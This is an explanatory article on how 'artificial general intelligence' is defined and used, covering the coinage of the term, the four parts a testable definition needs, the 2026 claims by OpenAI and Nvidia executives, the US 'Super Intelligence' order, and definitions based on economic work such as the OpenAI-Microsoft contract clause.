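# What "general intelligence" means in public and in research, and why AI is hard to compare with a child

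## The origin of the term and its basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can handle a wide range of mental tasks, rather than one or a few. Most people who use the term compare such a system with humans. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Beyond that, researchers disagree about which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and how many weaknesses to allow. Journalists and officials also compare AI with humans by giving it an age ("as smart as a four-year-old"), which raises similar problems.

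### Two separate coinages

The ambition is much older than the term. Historians generally credit John McCarthy with the phrase "artificial intelligence", which appears in a proposal of 31 August 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates, writes that researchers first aimed to build thinking machines, found the problem very hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s mostly turned to special-purpose solutions to specific problems. People now call the resulting systems narrow AI. The usual example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could only play chess.

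The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war from the same year, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried mainly about manufacturing with machines that copy themselves. A country that had them could multiply its arsenal within days, and its rivals would feel pressure to build first and perhaps to strike first. He thought advanced AI could lead to much the same dilemma even if the nanotechnology never worked.

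Gubrud used "advanced AGI" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people can use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs as different as running a mine and planning a battle. In Gubrud's account, people had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, so he needed a word for a machine that would remove that limit.

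Hardly anyone picked the phrase up. The version that spread came out of an email discussion around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he knew this title would provoke people, because narrow AI is "also real AI in its own sense". He was doing some narrow AI work himself, applying machine learning to genomic data. So he asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

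In a 2020 podcast, excerpted as AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel was less sure of the usual story. He said that either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher, suggested the term, and that both men may think they invented it. The group had also considered "broad AI" and "wide AI", while Pei Wang preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. In the book, published as *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that "in this book we christen it". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

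The editors could have used "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for something close to what they had in mind. Goertzel, in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gave two reasons for avoiding it. First, the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems and an odd thing to call Deep Blue. Second, the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program really has a mind, and the editors did not want to take a side on that in their title. "General" conveyed breadth and had the added appeal of echoing the "general intelligence" that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

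Goertzel has said that he also wanted a banner to attract money and collaborators. He found that many researchers were keeping quiet about their interest in general systems because they feared for their reputations. About forty people came to a first workshop in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Wang writes that many of the people involved saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the old label. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called the term "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those who pursued the real prize and those who supposedly wasted their effort on lesser aims. Some of those lesser aims, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance.

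This history partly explains the later confusion. Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research by what it was trying to build in the short term. That is enough to tell one research programme from another, but not to check whether the programme has succeeded.

### AGI, human-level AI, strong AI and superintelligence

The people who chose the word "general" accepted that it had limits. Goertzel conceded that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He and Wang wrote in 2007 that an AGI should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", but need not already be able to solve them all. On that reading, a system could count as an AGI before it was good at anything. On the reading that has since become common, an AGI can already do the things that people can do.

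Several neighbouring terms overlap with AGI, and an example of each helps to keep them apart.

An AGI, in the sense of breadth alone, would be a system that can make reasonable progress on tasks as different as a tax return, a physics problem and the rules of an unfamiliar card game. Human-level AI adds a fixed level of ability, such as doing all the work of an average office worker equally well. Strong AI, in Searle's sense, concerns what is going on inside the machine. Two people could agree about everything a machine can do, including hold a flawless conversation, and still disagree about whether it is strong AI, because one believes that it understands what it is saying and the other believes that it only manipulates symbols. Superintelligence would be far above the human range in nearly all mental work, doing better mathematics than the best mathematicians and planning better campaigns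 than the best generals.

The step from human-level AI to superintelligence may be short. *Nanotechnology and International Security* already argues that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. Goertzel similarly says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "The human level is an arbitrary point." But even if the two stages come close together in time, a claim to have reached one needs different evidence from a claim to have reached the other.

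In practice, people often confuse these terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US Marine Corps University, introduces its subject as "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and then defines AGI as strong AI, treating all three terms as synonyms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The order covers all AI, including spam filters, so "Super Intelligence" in an official US document doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for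 now.

### Breadth and level are separate

Much of this confusion comes from treating intelligence as a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom and superintelligence at the top. Musser explains that how well a system performs is independent of how general it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division but extremely narrow.

Early large language models were the reverse case, broad but weak. They would attempt a summary, a poem, a recipe or a sum, but did many of them badly. A large language model is an AI model that developers train to predict text. The model guesses each next word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. After each round of guesses, the developers adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that the correct words become more probable. Guessing well requires grammar and a fair amount of knowledge about the world, even though the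 task sounds as narrow as chess. For example, nobody can reliably finish the sentence "The capital of Peru is" without knowing some geography. Current chatbots, and the AI agents that carry out longer jobs on a computer, are built on such models.

Agüera y Arcas concludes from the breadth of language models' abilities that AGI arrived with them years ago. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the term also requires a system to do its many tasks about as well as a person. He has a good case if breadth is enough. Otherwise, the early models plainly fell short, and later models have to be tested to see whether they qualify.

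### The four parts of a testable definition

An operational definition specifies which measurement would settle whether a term applies. For AGI, it requires four choices: a set of tasks; a standard of comparison, usually the performance of some group of people; an aggregation rule, which combines many separate results into one number; and a threshold, the number at which a system counts as AGI.

An invented example shows how much each choice affects the result. Suppose a company has built an office assistant called Clerk and wants to know whether it is an AGI. The company picks five desk tasks, each marked out of 100, and gives them to both Clerk and typical office workers.

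| Task | Clerk's score | Typical office worker's score | Clerk as a percentage of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a contract | 90 | 45 | 200% |
| Sit a mathematics paper | 90 | 45 | 200% |
| Write a small program | 80 | 40 | 200% |
| Answer a letter of complaint | 75 | 75 | 100% |
| Run a month-long project | 20 | 80 | 25% |

The company aggregates the scores by taking the plain average of the last column, which is 145%. It sets the threshold at 100%, meaning "as good as a typical worker overall". Clerk passes, and the company announces it as an AGI.

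We can now change one choice at a time, starting with the tasks. Suppose a critic objects that people also have hands, and adds three jobs: folding laundry, changing a tyre, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The coffee task is a real proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Clerk has no body and scores zero on all three, so its average over eight tasks drops to about 91% and the verdict becomes "no". The term itself changed in roughly the opposite direction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was clear that machines would go on struggling with objects. The definitions then covered only cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

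If we instead compare Clerk on the five desk tasks with a specialist in each task who scores 100, its percentages are the same as its marks. They average 71%, and Clerk fails.

The aggregation rule is less noticeable, but it may matter most. A plain average lets Clerk's surplus in translation offset its failure at running a project, which doesn't help an employer who needs the project run. If the company caps every task at 100% so that extra skill in one can't make up for a gap in another, the average falls to 85% and Clerk fails. Clerk also fails, with a score of 25%, if the company uses the weakest task as the overall score, on the theory that a general system should have no large gaps.

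Last, someone might reasonably say that "general intelligence" ought to mean clearly better than a typical worker and set the threshold at 150%, which Clerk, at 145%, would narrowly miss.

Clerk is the same in every version, and each choice is reasonable. Two people can therefore agree on every mark in the table and still disagree about whether Clerk is an AGI. More testing will not resolve their disagreement unless they first agree on the definition.

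Researchers usually get their scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it must work out the goal itself. A benchmark does not settle what score would amount to general intelligence. Scores also depend on the test conditions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who had set a threshold of 80% would have had to decide which setup was fair.

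Few definitions have all four parts. Gubrud's has a set of tasks (nearly anything in industry or the military that needs a human mind) and a rough standard, the human intelligence that the machine would replace. It has no aggregation rule, and "essentially any" is only loosely a threshold. Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer in 2023 with a scheme that separates narrow from general systems and grades their performance in levels, up to "superhuman". But as Scientific American noted, they left open which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Public announcements tend to include even less. In September 2026, the heads of two technology companies suggested that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

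## How AGI is used in public discussion

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced AGI. By then, people were using the term publicly in at least five senses, and a claim that is true in one sense may well be false in another.

### Five public senses

Many people use "AGI" to mean a system that can do the work of a human worker. The best-known wording, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) repeated it in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, his report on OpenAI's September announcement. By this definition, a system qualifies as AGI because of how much paid work it can do, whether or not it thinks.

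Others mean something much more powerful. In a Fortune article of 9 September, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) introduced AGI as the technology "once imagined to both destroy and enrich human civilization". Some researchers also set the bar above the human level, so a system could do everything that people do and still not meet it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would still learn and reason much better than we do.

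Films have supplied a third sense of AGI, a machine that becomes self-aware. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, a column of 1 September 2026, opens with "Skynet has missed another appointment", a reference to the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. The next paragraph describes AGI as a machine that can match human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and the columnist doesn't mention the change in meaning. In Agüera y Arcas's experience, some people who say "AGI" really want to know whether a machine is conscious, and no score on a set of office tasks would answer that question.

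People also forecast when AGI will arrive. On 21 January 2025, at the press conference that announced Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank said that "AGI is coming very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him adding that AGI is "not the goal", because superintelligence comes after it. In a July 2026 podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, judged AGI to be very close and the model GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 龙. Forecasts like these are hard to compare because two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may mean different things by it, such as the equivalent of a good office worker or a superintelligence.

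Finally, a company can use AGI as a product milestone, applying the term to what it has just released. This use put the term in the headlines in September.

The examples above show only that all five senses are in use, and Agüera y Arcas was giving one well-placed insider's impression. Finding out how many people hold each view would take a survey.

### Brockman and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called the model a "generational leap". Asked whether it could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

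Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a fuller report of the briefing from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that brought it. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it). He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

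He made several claims of very different strength: a personal belief, a guess about how people in the future will see the present, a claim that a certain feeling is not unreasonable, and a slogan. It is hard to imagine a test result that would disprove any of them.

Some of the press coverage dropped Brockman's hedges, and a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that OpenAI had made a finding. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presented his remarks as an unqualified announcement. According to the summary under that headline, Brockman said that Astra qualifies as AGI, but Fried reports that he left that judgement to users. Franzen was closer to what Brockman said, writing that in the company's view the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI.

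The examples OpenAI gave at the launch were more specific than Brockman's remarks about them. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says the model can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. All of this is good evidence of breadth. But Brockman did not say how many such tasks would be enough or how reliably a system would have to do them, and Fried noted that it remained to be seen how well Astra would manage in real use without critical errors.

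Ben Goertzel, whose book gave the field its name, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a reservation, but an employer might hear it as a recommendation, since a system that does a researcher's tasks faster than the researcher is at least part of the way to outperforming people at valuable work. Goertzel and the employer could agree about what Astra does and still disagree about how close it is to AGI.

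Siegler was harsher. He thought Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become, and that OpenAI was being flippant about a word it had spent years loading with meaning. He expected the slogan to fill every headline and feed the public backlash against AI, since people would hear that everything had changed and then notice no difference the next morning. He thought it was potentially more important that earlier OpenAI models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If AI systems do more and more of the work of producing their successors, progress could speed up a great deal, whatever people call the result.

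### Huang's three positions in one year

Three days after the launch, on Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports his grounds, which were that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Roytburg reports that an earlier version of the post, which Huang deleted, gave the first figure as 300,000. The number of chips indicates how much computing OpenAI paid for but doesn't measure what the model can do.

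Huang had already declared AGI in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he took it to mean an AI that can create a company worth $1 billion. This was a partial definition, with one task and a threshold in dollars. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees such a business built by an agent alone, or by one person with an AI model. Huang did not mention the billion-dollar test in September.

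In between, on an earnings call on 26 August, he played down the idea. "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," he said, according to TechRadar. TechSpot adds that he called the milestone senseless and said what mattered was that AI was already doing productive and profitable work. With the qualifier "for many tasks", the claim is no longer about general intelligence, since a collection of chess computers and pocket calculators could also do many tasks.

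These positions are hard to reconcile. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra could not have brought it in September, and if the milestone is senseless, there was little reason to announce it. Perhaps Huang changed his mind as the models improved, but he has not explained what new ability made Astra count as AGI.

In response to the post, one cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang didn't have a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips, and TechSpot and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* remarked that he sounded like a man selling them. That incentive is a good reason to ask for a test, but it isn't evidence that Astra would fail one.

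Roytburg describes a ten-point test that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, to specify what a well-educated adult can do. The items include learning a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin also had an AI move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. That trial used GPT-5.6, so it is not evidence about Astra. Hardly any well-educated adults could manage the screenplay or Huang's billion-dollar company, so a test built on them sets a standard that its own comparison group would fail.

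Investors could first respond on Tuesday 8 September, after a long weekend. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%, SoftBank rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%. Luria said the winners were the companies most dependent on OpenAI, which Astra had put back in the lead after about a year. If he is right, investors were responding to OpenAI's competitive position, and the word "AGI" had little to do with the price movements.

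Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save today, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow and invest, so an expected surge in growth should push real rates up. His rule of thumb is that real rates rise by one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, so an economy expected to grow by 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have made a large climb of three to four points since 2021, but they are not close to 10%.

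Real interest rates are a sensible check on one of the five senses of AGI, because they ought to be much higher if investors believed that a civilisation-changing superintelligence had arrived. They are a weak check on the other senses. An AI could do most office work as well as a person and still take years to affect growth, because firms have to reorganise before they can use it.

### What other executives mean

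The heads of the large AI companies differ from one another about as much as the public does.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still uses the term AGI and has described it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. This standard is demanding. It is close to scoring the imaginary assistant Clerk by its weakest task, since a system that lacks one ability doesn't qualify, however good it is at everything else.

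Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complained that it is imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype, and he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. By this he meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks with a remote employee's tools, and can run as millions of copies at once. This description is much more specific than most definitions of AGI. It also sets a far higher standard than an average worker, so anyone who reports that "Amodei expects AGI soon" understates his claim.

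In August 2025, Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because different people and companies define it differently. But less than a year later, he said that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. A threshold sounds measurable, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" two months afterwards.

In a January 2024 interview about Meta's AGI plans, which Hanna and Bender cite, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. A company can pursue a goal that it can't define in a sentence, as many research programmes do, but outsiders then have no way to tell whether the company has reached it.

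### "Super Intelligence" in official language

While the companies argued over whether AGI had arrived, President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a term for something more capable than AGI. He had tried out the name in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a vote on his social network, Truth Social. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation. The voters were followers of the president's account who chose to respond, and both options were flattering. The vote measured which name they preferred but not what they thought either name meant.

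The White House issued the order, number 14434, within about a week under the title *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording.

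The order defines the new term using the definition of AI already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes a program that suggests which film to watch next. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition to Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the current one.

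Politico described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI at a time when people were calling for limits on its development, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The new term has spread quickly. The standards agency NIST announced that it was updating its communications to include it. On 4 October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that a new body had been announced under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members.

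Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was "an existing term of art". Many people who want limits on AI are worried about superintelligence in that older sense. An official who now says the government is "accelerating super intelligence" might mean that it is buying ordinary software faster, and a critic who calls for a halt to superintelligence might be misunderstood as wanting to ban ordinary software such as spam filters. Wiley Rein also expects practical problems if federal terms differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules, which all still refer to AI.

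Stanciuc describes two pages that Trump posted under the order's title, which carry his signature and those of six technology executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Brockman. The document is about an "Era of Super Intelligence", and Amodei signed it even though he avoids the term "AGI" because of the hype around it.

### Whether the vagueness serves fundraising

In a June 2025 essay, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow lead to endless abundance". They argue that definitions of it mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. In their view, the promise of AGI brings in billions in private investment and public spending and helps the recipients avoid accountability. They also blame it for policy decisions, including Stargate and the House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year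 ban on state AI laws.

There is good evidence for part of this. OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI precisely when money depended on it. Hanna and Bender report that a leaked agreement between the two companies tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Once the contract no longer depended on the term, Brockman could call AGI a spiritual concept, and he made that connection himself when the reporter pressed him. Huang's posts also fit the charge, since his evidence for AGI was the size of a customer's order. The motive isn't new, as Goertzel also wanted a term that would attract funding, though he had far less money to gain.

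It is harder to show that the vagueness brings in money. When Huang spoke to investors in August, he dismissed AGI and talked about profits, and Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. Nvidia's shares fell after both of his declarations in 2026, by 0.3% in March and 2% in September. Amodei has raised enormous sums while avoiding the term. Hanna and Bender offer no evidence that investors or members of Congress would have decided differently if they had had a precise definition.

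They also move from "the word is vague" to "there is nothing much behind it". This is the weakest part of the essay, because something described vaguely can still be real. They describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Developers do train the models that way, but it is a poor guide to what the models can do, as Astra's circuit boards and tax returns illustrate.

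Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, explains the vagueness more charitably by comparing AGI to the destination of a road trip, which can be clear from far off and become ambiguous only as you get close. Suppose a family sets out from London for Edinburgh. For the first three hundred miles, nobody needs to ask what "Edinburgh" means, because every place it could reasonably mean is up the same road. Near the end, they have to choose between the city boundary, the railway station and their hotel, and two passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived and both be right.

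The same thing happens with Clerk's scores. If Clerk had scored 5 out of 100 on every task, it would have failed under any choice of tasks, comparison group, aggregation rule and threshold that we considered, so nobody would have needed to agree on the details. The definitions gave different results because Clerk was very good at some tasks and bad at others. So in 2007 researchers could share a loose idea of AGI without much difficulty. By 2026, Musser observes, AI systems had met some of the older definitions for years but still lacked faculties that other definitions treated as essential.

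Irving's comparison is a better defence of forecasting AGI than of announcing it. When Son said in January 2025 that AGI was coming, he could reasonably leave open where exactly it begins. But Huang said in September 2026 that it was here, and whether that is true depends on where it begins.

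## Definitions by economic work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This wording is attractive because economists already count jobs, hours and wages, so it seems possible to check whether the definition applies without first settling what intelligence is. The definition mentions neither intelligence nor generality, so many narrow machines, each better than people at one job, could together satisfy it.

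### The charter, phrase by phrase

The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes ordinary tools. A spreadsheet adds up figures better than any accountant, but a person has to choose the figures. OpenAI's charter does not specify how long a system must work alone or how often it may ask for help, so it is unclear whether the AI that moved Basil Halperin's playlists counts as highly autonomous. The AI finished the job, but he had to watch it for three hours.

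The phrase "outperform humans" leaves it unclear which humans are meant. An AI might write better contracts than most people but worse ones than most lawyers. It is also unclear whether outperforming means doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. Many customers would choose a slightly clumsy translation that arrives in a minute for a few pence over a good one that takes a week.

"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that someone pays for, which would include a nanny's childcare but not the same care given by a parent. "Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what the total is.

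OpenAI did not exclude physical work, and including it makes a large difference to the answer. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots, defined as autonomous machines that sense and act, can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, and that the tasks they can do make up 34% of all working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of time, physical work takes up about 45% of working hours. An AI without a body would then have to outperform people at nearly everything else to get past half. Anthropic also finds that either robots or language models can do some version of about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. But the robots can do their tasks mostly in limited settings, which is some way short of outperforming a person.

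The choice of weights matters just as much. Suppose a town has 100 workers in four occupations, and an AI system outperforms people at everything the developers and accountants do but can't do the other two jobs at all.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Total wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | Yes |
| Accountant | 20 | $100,000 | $2.0 million | Yes |
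| Warehouse worker | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| Home carer | 30 | $30,000 | $0.9 million | No |

The AI can do 40% of the town's jobs, but those jobs account for $5.0 million of the town's $7.4 million in wages, or 68%. It is therefore an AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by the number of jobs.

Now suppose the town's firms start using the AI. Everyone keeps their job, but competition from the AI pushes developers' pay down to $50,000 and accountants' pay down to $40,000. The work the AI can do is now worth $1.8 million out of $4.2 million, or 43%, so it no longer counts as an AGI when work is measured by wages, even though its abilities haven't changed.

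Whether AI meets this definition depends on which year's jobs we count. Work that machines can do cheaply tends to fall in price, and people move into work that machines can't do. In 1800 most working Americans farmed, so today's self-driving tractors and milking robots would go a long way towards doing "most economically valuable work" by that year's standards. Farming now employs a tiny share of Americans, and nobody considers these machines AGI. If the definition refers to whatever people are currently paid to do, the standard rises as AI advances. Fixing a year, such as 2018, would keep the standard constant, but the test would gradually include more work that nobody needs done.

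### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. The largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, defines it more exactly as unaided machines doing every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

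Replacing "most" with "every" removes the weighting problem, because a system that can do every job can also do all the work that earns wages. It also settles whether physical work counts (it does) and whether price matters. But it sets a very strict threshold. If machines could do everything except fit a kitchen, HLMI would not have arrived, even though the economy would have changed radically.

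The survey's median date for HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. For the "full automation of labour", the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to deployment, which they say full automation requires as well as capability. That explanation doesn't fit the survey well, because respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation and were again told to ignore adoption. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation too. The 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers. Both medians also look late now, since by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power were in the 2030s.

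For their report, Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most paid work, in many different fields, at least as well as people. They call this similar to OpenAI's definition, but it is easier to meet because a system only has to match people's performance and does not have to be highly autonomous.

### The agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI has not always kept to its own wording either. Its website has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. Having two definitions is more awkward in a contract than in publicity, and from 2019 OpenAI had a contract that depended on the term.

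*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. This implied that the licence would stop at AGI. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to anything OpenAI developed afterwards. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. Only OpenAI's board could make the declaration, so OpenAI could decide when Microsoft's rights ended, using a definition that gave it wide discretion.

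In December 2024, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the previous year on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach it only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion.

This is a very odd definition of general intelligence, though it makes sense as a contract term, because it meant Microsoft could not lose the technology until OpenAI had something capable of paying its investors in full. The threshold came from what OpenAI owed, so a different funding round would have produced a different one. Apple has made roughly $100 billion in annual profit for several years, largely by selling phones, so a product does not need general intelligence to earn that much. An AI that could do every job might earn very little if its developer gave it away or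 if rivals sold equally good ones. The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast.

On 28 October 2025 the companies ended the board's sole authority by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It was also now free to pursue AGI on its own or with others.

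The panel would decide, but the announcement did not include the criteria its experts would apply. The other changes made the decision matter less, because Microsoft would no longer lose the models themselves. Both companies seem to have found it easier to limit the damage from a disputed declaration than to write a definition that left no room for argument.

The companies said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. This confirmed that the contract had its own definition, separate from any on OpenAI's website. The companies had not published it, so outsiders could not test a model against the only definition of AGI that had legal consequences.

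Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that abandoned the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge read it the same way. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The agreement now relies on dates and a cap on payments, which can be checked without a panel of experts.

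The day before, OpenAI had published new principles that put less weight on AGI than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Measuring performance on tasks

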